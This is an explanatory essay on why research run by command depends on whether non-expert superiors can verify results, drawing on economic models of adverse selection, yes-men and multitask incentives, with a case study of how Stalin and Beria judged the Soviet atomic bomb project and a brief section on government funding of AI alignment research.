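# Why research by command depends on whether superiors can verify the results

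## What does it mean for a superior to verify research?

In command research, a superior sets the goal, chooses the staff and pays for the work, then rewards or punishes the researchers according to what they produce. States have run large projects this way, including the Soviet atomic bomb project. Some delivered what the leadership had asked for, while others produced false results for decades. One explanation is that command works only when the superior can tell success from failure.

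Research results range from those a superior can verify himself, such as a bomb, to those he can't, such as a theory in physics. A head of government who has never opened a physics textbook can tell whether a bomb detonated, but he has no such way to check general relativity. Physicists confirmed Einstein's theoretical work by detecting gravitational waves a century later. According to *Saving Science* (Sarewitz, 2016), this took billions of dollars of public money and decades of work by large teams. A minister who wants to know whether the detection was genuine still has to ask a physicist.

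The superior may be a person or an office, and the argument assumes that he is not an expert in the field. A result is verifiable if he can determine whether it succeeded without trusting the people who produced it. It is expert-checkable if competent specialists can judge it but he cannot. Which term applies depends on the superior as well as the result. For example, a firm's claim about how far its torpedo travels may be verifiable for a navy that owns a firing range, but only expert-checkable for a finance ministry that sees just the firm's report.

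Verifying a result does not require understanding it. Nelson (2002) points out in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. An admiral could verify the remedy by counting the sick.

### Four conditions

Four conditions cover most of what has to hold before a layman can verify a result.

1. The superior fixes the test of success in advance. The American moon programme had to put a crew on the moon and bring it home, and nobody could swap that for an easier test afterwards.
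2. A layman can see the result. Anyone can open a website and find out whether it works, though a team of engineers may have needed years to build it.
3. The people under judgement do not control the test. A navy that fires a new torpedo on its own range does not depend on the maker's figures.
4. The answer comes in time to act on. The earliest jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, so a claim to have doubled that interval takes days of running to check.

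These four conditions are a checklist for comparing cases, not an established theory. They aren't weighted, and real projects will often meet one only partly. They are listed separately because a case can meet some and fail others. For example, a catastrophic reactor accident would be visible to everybody and hard to hide, but the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed in 1972 that directly measuring the chance of one would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg, whose argument Sarewitz retells, used the term "trans-science" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Specialists can't settle those questions either, so they are not even expert-checkable.

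Machine learning has a similar list. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the source of the website example, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution looks like, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and better solutions can be ranked above worse ones. The first two match two of the four conditions fairly well. The list doesn't cover who controls the test, which matters a great deal when people's careers depend on the result.

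Wei also notes that preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but checking it with a good set of test cases is quick. A superior can therefore make work somewhat easier to verify by having somebody write the test before it begins. This is not always enough. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to verify.

### The outcome and the choices on the way to it

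A buyer of finished goods can test them before paying. Farley (2014), in *Sunday Book Review*, follows Katherine Epstein's history of the torpedo in describing how navies lost this ability at the end of the nineteenth century. Advanced naval weapons had become so expensive to develop, and had so few possible customers, that private firms would not risk their own capital on inventing them. The state had to pay beforehand, through grants or guaranteed purchases, and choose among people and plans before there was a weapon to test.

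Judging such choices is a different task from judging the weapon. The management scholar William Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979) draws the general distinction between measuring what people produce and watching how they behave. The owner of a tin-can plant understands the process completely, so he can tell that it is making proper cans by watching the workers and machines, without looking at a can. The owner of a fashion boutique cannot write down rules for being a good buyer, but she can identify one from markdowns and sales figures. The Apollo programme allowed both kinds of control, and hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step because a single failure was too serious to risk. A corporate research laboratory allows neither, because nobody can specify the behaviour that leads to a breakthrough, and the value of a discovery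 may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to show. Ouchi thought that organisations in this position fall back on careful recruitment and on ceremonies such as seminars, society meetings and journal articles.

The superior in command research is at best in the boutique owner's position. A president could follow the splashdown of a moon flight, while ground controllers could follow its steps. The US Navy's Polaris missile, launched from submarines, shows how little a superior may know about the steps even when the project goes well. Harvey Sapolsky's history of the programme calls it a success in its subtitle. According to the Navy Department Library's summary of the book, Vice Admiral William Raborn and his subordinates used a formal planning method called PERT, the program evaluation and review technique, to disguise informal and flexible decision-making. The method shielded the programme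 from review by the Navy Department and Congress. Raborn's superiors could still judge whether the missile flew.

A superior can sometimes skip judging the researchers' choices if it will be obvious whether the result works. But until the final test, he can't tell which of two rival designs deserves the money, and if the test fails, he won't know why.

In one counterexample, laymen helped choose which research to fund and seem to have made at least one choice better than the specialists. In 1992 Congress gave the US Army $210 million for peer-reviewed research on breast cancer, and the Army let patient advocates take part in the final selection of projects. Sarewitz reports that the first round of grants funded work on a targeted therapy that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had turned down several times. The work led to the drug Herceptin, and its lead scientist, Dennis Slamon,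 credited the advocates with the programme's openness to such projects. But a single success is weak evidence, and Fran Visco, who led the advocates, concluded after two decades that the money had created more problems than success. The advocates had also worked hard to learn the science, unlike the superior assumed above.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In its strong form, the claim about verification is that command research succeeds only when superiors can verify the results. This would be refuted by one clear case in which a project run by order produced findings that held up, even though the superior could not tell good results from bad. Ouchi argues that people who work together must be able either to trust or to monitor each other, so an organisation can tolerate great uncertainty about performance if its members hardly differ in their goals. This suggests looking for a counterexample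 among scientists who badly want what their ruler wants, since he may get it without being able to check.

The weak form of the claim is that verifiability raises the chance of success. A single counterexample doesn't undermine this. Evidence against it would be a comparison of many projects, similar in funding and difficulty, in which the unverifiable ones did just as well.

It is hard to match fields for difficulty. Nelson asked why human know-how has advanced so unevenly, and his tentative answer was that it advances where people can run well-defined experiments and get "sharp and reliable feedback on the results". Such feedback helps to build a strong applied science, which then guides further improvement. If he is right, the fields in which a minister can see results may be the same fields in which researchers can learn quickly, and those fields might have succeeded even if the minister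 could not see the results. Researchers usually get good feedback in the same fields where ministers can see results, but only what ministers can see bears directly on the claim about command.

The American record has the same problem. Sarewitz contrasts two ways of spending public money. Federal funding of basic research rose from $265 million in 1953 to $38 billion in 2012 under an arrangement in which, in his words, "only scientists could evaluate the research they were doing". The Department of Defense wanted engines, satellites and computers that worked, and he traces eleven of the thirteen technologies essential to the iPhone to military investment. "Technology keeps science honest", he writes, which fits the weak claim. But he also credits the military with abundant money, long-term focus and shelter from the market, and he counts missile defence and the F-35 fighter among its expensive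 troubles. His essay is a polemic based on selected cases, and it can't show how much of the military's success came from being able to see whether the product worked.

In either form, "success" has to mean that the results held up, since otherwise a fraud that pleased its patron would count. Whether a project counts as verifiable has to depend on the test as it stood beforehand, or every success will look verifiable in hindsight. Neither form implies that verifiability is enough for success. Nelson observed in 2002 that medicine had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but none for breast or prostate cancer, and this is hardly because doctors couldn't recognise a cure.

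### Three rules for technological fixes

The published work most similar to the four conditions is a set of rules that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed in *Nature* in December 2008. They were writing about the "technological fix". According to Johnston (2018), Weinberg coined this term in 1965 for the use of engineering to get round problems that people usually consider social, political or cultural. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to help policymakers predict which problems research could solve reasonably soon.

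Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* lists the rules. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. Research is most likely to make a decisive contribution when it improves an existing standardised technical core.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccines with the teaching of reading, both of which have attracted a great deal of research. A vaccine contains nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in what they called a "notoriously dysfunctional health care system", as quoted in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Its benefit is hard to dispute, which lets doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers coordinate, and opposition to vaccines has not stopped their long advance.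 The core of vaccination is more than two centuries old and came from trial guided by folk wisdom, not from basic research. No method of teaching reading has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century.

Nelson's earlier essay explained why research on education is hard to verify. What works in one classroom may fail in the next, because the result depends on the teacher, the other children and the pupils' lives outside school. Experimenters can't describe a teaching method precisely enough for others to know whether they are repeating it, whereas almost everyone can follow an instruction to swallow lime juice well enough. The lasting effects of a teaching method may also take years to appear, and researchers have to weigh several kinds of effect against each other.

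Of Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules, only the one about unambiguous criteria overlaps with the four conditions. Even that rule concerns a whole society that needs to agree on whether something works, whereas command research involves one superior and subordinates who may have reasons to deceive him. The other two rules concern the technology itself, and they suggest a rival explanation for successful command, that the state may have ordered improvements to something that already worked. A fair test of the claim about verification has to account for this possibility.

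Sarewitz and Nelson advised governments to still fund research on problems that fail the rules, but as fundamental and exploratory work that may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure. The rules also don't settle every choice. When Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change, they favoured research on taking carbon dioxide out of the air over research on low-carbon energy, a conclusion that Hill expected to be contested. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, call the rules a broad heuristic for assessing technology and propose using them as a screening step within a longer process of choice. The four conditions should also be treated as no more than a broad heuristic.

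### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A government might want such research for security, since a capable system with the wrong aims could act beyond anyone's control. It might also want it for economic reasons. A UK government press release of July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

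So far the British money has gone out as grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, in awards of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers applied for the money, and a board of specialists advises the programme. A government that directly commanded the field would have to judge the results itself, which even specialists find difficult.

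## Why would research go wrong when the superior cannot judge it?

A superior who cannot judge results still has to hire researchers, reward some of them and read what they send him. Economists have modelled how ignorance affects each of these tasks, though mostly with used cars, office workers and schoolteachers in mind. In their models, problems arise without anyone being stupid or wicked, because sensible people respond to what the superior can and can't see.

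### Equal pay for unequal researchers

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is any good, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is less than a good car is worth. Owners of good cars keep them, the average gets worse, and the price falls further.

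In Akerlof's example, cars vary evenly in value from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car 50% more than its owner does, so every car should change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of p/2 to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, so buyers won't pay p. This is true at every price, so no cars sell. Akerlof connected this to what insurers called adverse selection, where the people most eager to buy a policy are those who expect to need it.

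A state laboratory can lose its good physicists in a similar way. Suppose half the physicists who apply are good and half are bad. A good one does work worth 10 to the state and could earn 7 elsewhere, while a bad one does work worth 2 and could earn 1. The superior can't tell them apart, so he offers everyone 6, the value of the average applicant's work. The good physicists leave for 7. When he realises that only bad ones remain, he cuts the wage to 2, which they still accept. If he could identify the good physicists, he could pay them 8 and both sides would gain.

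A ruler doesn't have to break even, so he could pay everyone 7 and lose 1 on each hire. But a wage of 7 is very attractive to people who could earn only 1 elsewhere, and if four bad physicists now apply for every good one, the average hire is worth only 3.6.

The superior could also forbid good physicists to leave, whereas a buyer of used cars can't keep the sellers of good cars in the market. This keeps able people in the laboratory but gives them no reason to do good work. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. A physicist who spends an extra year checking a result slightly improves the ministry's opinion of physicists in general, but he earns the same as a colleague who didn't check.

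The argument applies to projects as well as people. If a minister can't assess promises, a team that honestly asks for ten years will tend to lose to one that promises the same result in two. Akerlof thought dishonesty did more harm by driving out honest businesses than through the money lost to cheats.

Two assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that sellers know more than buyers, but researchers are often wrong about their own ideas, and in Akerlof's model trade goes ahead when both sides are equally ignorant. The second is that good researchers have somewhere better to go. If they do, a laboratory of sincere researchers can still suffer adverse selection, because a rival employer who can recognise talent will hire away the best of them, even if they don't know they are the best.

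Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets deal with the problem, and he counts the PhD and even the Nobel Prize as certificates of quality. Most of these are hard to apply to unverifiable research. A guarantee would mean paying researchers only if the result holds up, so somebody has to find out whether it does. A brand name disciplines its owner because disappointed customers stop buying, but they must first notice that the product was bad. Certificates look more promising, provided that the certifier is competent and the superior has reason to trust him.

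### Reports that lean towards the superior's opinion

Once the superior has hired researchers, he has to get them to work. If he can't check their findings against the world, he may check them against his own impression. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that this gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. Although the boss in the model doesn't want flattery, he gets it because he has to reward effort somehow.

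*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who wants to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding will be. The boss has his own, less accurate estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two know, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

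Whether this produces yes-men depends on how much the employee knows about what the boss thinks. If he knows nothing, his own finding is also his best guess at the boss's estimate, and he reports it honestly. If he has picked up some hint of the boss's opinion, he does better by leaning towards it. A simple formula illustrates this, though it is not Prendergast's own algebra:

report = (1 − w) × own finding + w × perceived opinion of the superior

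w = (r + b) / (r + b + h)

Here r, b and h are error variances, or average squared errors. The variance is r for the researcher's finding, b for the superior's impression, and h for the researcher's reading of that impression. The formula assumes that the three errors are independent and that neither man has any other information.

Suppose a researcher's tests indicate that a new process will raise a steelworks' output by 10 per cent, and he gathers from the minister's speeches that the minister expects 20. Let r be 10, b be 40 and h be 50. Then w is 50/100, or one half, and the researcher reports 15 per cent. Even an honest researcher would give the minister's view some weight, since it contains a little information about the process. But he would give it a weight of only r/(r + b + h), or one tenth, and report 11 per cent, so the other 4 points in the first researcher's report are there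 to please the minister.

A shrewd minister will expect the report to lean toward his own opinion and may try to correct it. He knows his opinion but not exactly how the researcher perceived it, so any error in that perception ends up in the corrected figure. With these numbers, the laboratory's finding had an error variance of 10, but the corrected figure has one of 60. His own uninformed impression has a variance of only 40, so he has learned little from the investigation he paid for.

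The excess lean in this example is b/(r + b + h), which grows with b. So if two superiors are equally easy to read, the more ignorant one gets the more distorted report. A superior who is harder to read gets a less distorted one. If h were 950 instead of 50, w would fall to one twentieth and the researcher would report 10.5. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) likewise finds that a manager who shares what she knows with a worker may weaken his incentives. A ruler whose views fill the newspapers can't keep them private the way a department head can.

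Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they will then work less hard. She also expected that workers' urge to conform would move decisions towards the top of the organisation. This seems especially unfortunate in research, where the person at the top usually knows least.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, raise a theoretical objection, arguing that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to tell the truth. In the steel example, the minister could ask the researcher for two separate numbers, the test result and his guess at the minister's opinion, then combine them with the formula and pay according to how close the combination comes to the minister's real view. The researcher would gain nothing by misstating either number,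 and he would still have a reason to test carefully. But the minister would need to know how reliable everybody's information was, and the researcher would have to believe that writing "you think 20 and the answer is 10" wouldn't hurt his career, which few subordinates of a dictator seem likely to believe.

The model also depends on nobody learning the truth in time to use it. If the steelworks can run the process next month, the minister can pay by tonnage instead of relying on opinions. Research often can't be tested that quickly. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (Foschi and Santos-Pinto, 2021) lists academic papers among the kinds of output whose quality may become clear only long after the worker has been paid.

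Advisers may slant their recommendations even when they want nearly the same things as the superior. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and mostly shares the decision-maker's preferences, but doesn't care what she could do with the money if she rejected them all. He worries that she will reject everything, so he recommends a project that looks good to her, even when another would be better for both. A scientist who privately favours an obscure line of work might similarly propose a fashionable one because the ministry will fund it. Che and colleagues find that if the decision-maker can't use payments to correct pandering, some remains even under the best possible decision procedure.

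### Bonuses for what can be counted

A superior who distrusts his own impressions can instead pay for countable output such as papers, patents or prototypes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers for pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes the test answers.

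A hypothetical researcher has 40 hours a week to divide between writing papers, which the ministry counts, and checking whether his results are true, which it can't see. An hour of either tires him equally. He cares about being right and values each hour of checking at 3. Without a bonus, he spends all 40 hours checking, which is worth 120 to him.

The ministry now offers a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of papers. A week of writing would earn him 80, so he keeps checking. If the ministry raises the bonus to 4, a week of writing earns 160 and he stops checking entirely, since splitting the week evenly would earn only 140. He switches all at once, at a bonus of 3, because every hour of checking is worth the same to him.

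The ministry will probably think its bonus has worked, because the smaller bonus had no effect, the larger one produced many more papers, and the statistics never included the checking that stopped. If an hour of checking was worth 10 to the state and an hour of paper-writing is worth 5, the value of his week has dropped from 400 to 200, and the state is paying him an extra 160 for the change.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own version, the worker enjoys working up to a point and, on a fixed wage, will divide his effort however his employer asks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, takes all his effort away from the unmeasured one. They prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

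Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain a difference between building contracts. Commercial builders often face penalties or rewards for finishing on time, but homeowners who are remodelling rarely insist on such terms, even though delays make them miserable. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, so they can push for speed without getting shoddy work. They admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change the design halfway through. If their explanation is right, setting a deadline is much less risky for building a bomb than for developing a theory, because the superior will find out if the bomb's builders cut corners.

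The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. When tasks compete for effort, each extra unit of measured work displaces some unmeasured work. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus equals the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If measured work is worth 4 a unit, unmeasured work is worth 6, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 4 − 3, or 1. If unmeasured work were worth 10, the best bonus would be −1, and the employer should discourage the measured work. But if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the second term is added instead of subtracted, and the bonus should be larger. An experimenter who understands his apparatus better for having built it may be in this position, and paying him for finished apparatus would then do little harm.

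Holmstrom and Milgrom propose two further remedies for an employer who can't measure everything. He can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. He can also restrict what people do on the side, since removing temptations partly substitutes for rewarding performance. Separating the tasks doesn't help much when a single piece of work has some qualities that can be measured and others that can't, as a scientific paper does. AI research steered by a metric has the same problem.

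Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, blame bad measures and defend performance pay itself. They note that firms often supplement a crude measure with a manager's subjective assessment. That makes sense when the manager understands the work. A superior who doesn't will again compare reports with his own impression, and his researchers will start slanting their reports towards it again.

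### What an unchallenged ruler adds

Most of the models so far would apply to a private foundation as well as to a dictatorship. But a ruler whom nobody can overrule or easily remove makes several things worse.

A ruler can punish much more severely than a firm, so researchers have more to fear from reporting failure. Suppose the punishment is 10 for admitting a failure and 30 for being caught hiding one. If a researcher puts the chance of discovery at one in five, hiding the failure brings an average punishment of 6, so he hides it. Harsher punishment is a poor substitute for being able to check results. Doubling both punishments wouldn't change his choice, because 12 is still less than 20, but he would confess if he thought the chance of discovery was above one in three.

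The ruler could instead double only the punishment for concealment, so that the average punishment would be 12 for concealing and 10 for confessing. But he would have to tell liars from people who had made an honest mistake, which is hard for a superior who can't judge research. He would also have to be lenient with those who confess. A firm can promise leniency in a contract that a court can enforce, whereas a ruler can change his mind. Even if he did both, officials who have already spent heavily on a project may not want to hear that it has failed.

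The ruler may also be the only source of money. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that yes-men are chiefly a problem of government, since firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. The comment appeared in a journal of free-market economics and is openly partisan. Moreover, many research firms would run out of money long before anyone knew whether their ideas were good. But competition among funders can matter even when all of them are public, as it did when the Army paid for the Herceptin research. If a single ruler controls all the money, a project he mistakenly refuses may never be funded.

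Having no second funder, however, reduces adverse selection. The good physicist in the earlier example left because somebody offered him 7, and without that offer he may stay. He could still emigrate, or move into a field where the authorities leave people alone.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* models how a ruler chooses a chief minister who might betray him. A capable minister is better at working out whether a plot would succeed, which makes him both useful and dangerous. So a ruler who feels insecure may deliberately appoint somebody mediocre. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

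Suppose an able minister produces 10 more units of value for the ruler than a mediocre one but raises the risk of a coup by 5 percentage points. If the ruler values staying in power at 100 units, the added risk is an expected loss of 5, so he should hire the able minister. If he values it at 400, the expected loss is 20, so he should hire the mediocre one. Rulers who expect to be killed if they lose power presumably value keeping it very highly.

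*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) takes a different approach to the same question. In its model, a subordinate decides in each period how loyal to be, and that loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. The model also includes the subordinate's other options, so an able official with good prospects under a successor has less reason to stay loyal to the present ruler.

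This argument applies better to the minister or police chief who supervises scientists than to the scientists themselves, few of whom could overthrow the ruler. If the ruler picks that supervisor for loyalty, he may lose the one official who could have told him which physicists to believe. An incompetent head of the rocket programme will embarrass him when rockets explode, but he may never notice the harm done by an incompetent head of a theoretical institute, so choosing for loyalty there seems to have no drawback.

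None of this predicts how a given dictator will behave. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists who wrote the viziers paper called it a "toy model", good for illustrating events but often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts.

### Curiosity and professional reputation

Scientists often work for reasons other than pay, and this can change the result in each of the models. In the laboratory example, a good physicist who values his enjoyment of the work at 2 would stay for a wage of 6, because the total of 8 is more than the 7 he could get elsewhere. The superior would then keep everyone and pay no more than the average hire is worth. In the bonus example, the researcher valued an hour of checking at 3. If he valued it at 20, the ministry's bonus of 4 wouldn't tempt him.

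Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, and they show that a fixed wage gives the best possible outcome if employer and worker share exactly the same objective. Ouchi similarly argues that organisations can do without monitoring when their members want the same things. But a curious researcher wants to answer his own question, which may not be his superior's. A ruler who demands a better fertiliser and hires people fascinated by plant genetics may get excellent research on genetics instead.

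Scientists who care about their professional reputation are judged by colleagues who can tell good work from bad. A chemist who hopes to impress chemists abroad has a reason to report what he found, whatever his minister thinks. For this to work, he has to be able to publish, and his colleagues have to be free to say that he is wrong. Command research often involves secrecy, which keeps him from publishing, and political pressure, which keeps colleagues from criticizing him. Reputation can also encourage the wrong sort of caution, since a scientist may look careless if he reports an unexpected result, or incompetent if he changes his mind.

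The evidence on how real workers behave is thinner than the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies that fit their model, in which electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999), a survey of the field, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay but less evidence that employers design contracts as the theory predicts. It also concluded that economists still knew little about incentives for workers whose output is hard to measure, a group that includes most researchers.

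Even taken at face value, the models support only the weak form of the claim about verification, that a superior who can't judge research will get less truth for his money and have trouble recognising it. They don't imply that he will get none. The steel researcher inflated his report to 15 per cent, but that was still closer to his finding than the minister's 20. A badly paid laboratory may keep a few brilliant people who have nowhere else to go, and one of them may be right.

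## How did Soviet leaders know the atomic bomb and the rocket worked?

Soviet scientists exploded an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Joseph Stalin made the bomb a national priority. The economists' models predict a bad outcome for such a project. Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who controlled it, knew no nuclear physics. Beria had run the secret police since 1938, so the scientists had good reason to hide failures from him. Secrecy also kept them from publishing work that colleagues abroad could criticise.

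### What Stalin learned from Hiroshima

Soviet leaders had heard about atomic bombs long before they took them seriously. Soviet intelligence obtained a British report in 1941 which concluded that a bomb was feasible, but Beria was not interested, according to *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish's (1996) account of a reunion of project veterans. Stalin approved a small programme during the war, and in 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist spying for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, later reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July 1945 and use it on Japan if it worked. Even then, neither Stalin nor Beria understood how much the weapon would matter, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work. After the Americans used it, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask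 for whatever you like."

Until August 1945, only experts could judge whether an atomic bomb was possible, so Stalin would have had to take the word of physicists or spies. After Hiroshima, he could be sure that it was possible, though he still didn't know whether his scientists could build one.

His earlier doubts may not have delayed the bomb much. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at Russia's nuclear weapons centre, argues that an earlier decision would not have produced it much sooner, because the Soviet Union had almost no uranium.

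### Beria's committee

On 20 August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of a Special Committee of senior officials and scientists. Its decisions had no legal force, according to Chernyshev, but Stalin approved them as government decrees, which went out to the ministries about a week later. Beria sent Stalin short memos with a summary and, when Stalin had to decide something, a recommendation. Stalin therefore saw technical questions only after the scientists and Beria had simplified them.

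Soviet physicists had published and held conferences with foreign colleagues throughout the 1930s, so specialists already knew who was good, and the committee could draw on their judgment. In 1940 Abram Ioffe, who headed the leading physics institute in Leningrad, had named Kurchatov as the best person to manage all work on uranium.

The government also fixed the goal early. In June 1946 it ordered two bombs, one plutonium and one uranium, and set dates for presenting them for official tests. Three months earlier Stalin had signed a list of prizes for particular achievements. For example, whoever led the development of a proven method for producing plutonium would get a million roubles and a Stalin Prize, but only once industry had accepted the method.

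The deadlines were less useful, because any official could see that a date had passed, but not whether the physicists had been slow or the problem had been hard. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), an economic history of the project, describes a decree of February 1948 in which the government admitted that the bomb's main components were late and blamed unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. The decree moved the plutonium bomb's deadline to March 1949, and the designers missed that date by almost six months. Some dates had no technical basis, since according to Reed and Kramish the project's managers set milestones for occasions such as Stalin's birthday.

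### A stolen design as a reference

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Beria now had two sources of information about how to build one, his spies and his scientists. He trusted neither, but he could in principle check each against the other.

This check was weaker than it sounds because Beria couldn't make the comparison himself. All the intelligence went to Kurchatov, who at first feared that it might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Shamberg reports that it took a lot of calculation and experiment to establish that it was authentic. Beria therefore relied on the head of the project to interpret the evidence he wanted to use to check the project.

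Kurchatov and the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, had a better check on their own staff. Almost nobody else knew about the stolen design, and many engineers learned only in the 1990s that they had been following it. The engineers therefore had to justify their technical choices from their own work. If they arrived at the American answer, that was some evidence that both they and the spies were right. The evidence was not fully independent, because Khariton had seen the design and gave the engineers general instructions.

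Khariton said in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. Copying made Beria's position easier because he could ask whether a design matched one that had already exploded, instead of whether it was good. According to Shamberg, Stalin and his aides wanted the American design partly because they did not believe Soviet scientists could produce an original one.

The scientists did have a better design. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four physicists reported calculations and experiments that favoured it over the American one. When they tested it in 1951, it was about twice as powerful as the copy and weighed little more than half as much. Khariton and his fellow physicist Yurii Smirnov later wrote that copying had slowed this work. But Khariton, who could judge both designs, still thought it would have been irresponsible to use anything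 except the proven one for the first test. The leaders' ignorance therefore does not fully explain the choice to copy.

Historians and participants disagree about how much the spies contributed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed most of the credit. Khariton and Smirnov reject that claim in *The Khariton version*. Khariton had his own reputation to defend, but Vladimir Barkovsky, a retired intelligence officer with the opposite interest, told the Dubna reunion that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems. Shamberg cites several publications that estimate that copying saved about a year.

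Even with a complete design, Soviet scientists still had much to do. Barkovsky said that it was almost impossible to steal the practical knowledge needed for processing reactor fuel and working the metal. Soviet chemists devised a process for extracting plutonium that was supposed to purify it by a factor of a million. They achieved a factor of 860 and had to start over.

### What Beria could see of the reactor

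A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium. Kurchatov's team achieved the first Soviet chain reaction on 25 December 1946 in a small experimental reactor called F-1. For a physicist this was a major result, because it showed that the team could sustain and control the reaction needed to make plutonium.

Beria came to see it a few days later. According to PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators*, the needle of the measuring instrument ran off the scale, and Beria asked, "Is that all?" He wanted to go closer, but Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous, which made Beria more suspicious. PBS gives no source for this story, so it should count as an anecdote.

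If the story is true, Beria had good reason to be suspicious. He could see a needle move, but Kurchatov's team had supplied the instrument. Only experts could confirm that the movement meant a chain reaction, and all the available experts worked for the project. Keeping Beria away from the reactor for his own safety would not have shown that it worked, because a physicist with a fake reactor would have given the same reason.

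The next steps were somewhat easier for Soviet leaders to follow. The large production reactor started in June 1948, and by the end of March 1949 the chemists had made their first 8.7 grams of plutonium metal. Beria could have watched someone weigh the metal, but he would have needed a chemist to tell him it was plutonium.

### The test

Beria arrived at the test site in Kazakhstan on 26 August 1949. The builders had put up a tower about 37 metres high for the bomb and surrounded it with houses, a railway bridge, 53 aircraft, 25 tanks and self-propelled guns, and more than 1,500 animals. These targets helped the scientists measure the explosion, and anyone could recognise the damage to them.

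The bomb exploded at seven in the morning on 29 August. About twenty minutes later, two lead-shielded tanks drove to the centre of the field, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. Beria and Kurchatov reported to Stalin the next day that the explosion had been equivalent to at least 10,000 tons of TNT.

Beria reportedly wanted more proof than what he had seen himself. In a story that Shamberg takes from two popular Russian books, he telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had watched an American atomic test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and asked whether the Soviet explosion looked the same and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. Meshcheryakov was well placed to compare the explosions, but he was also deputy director of Kurchatov's laboratory, so even this check depended on someone inside the project.

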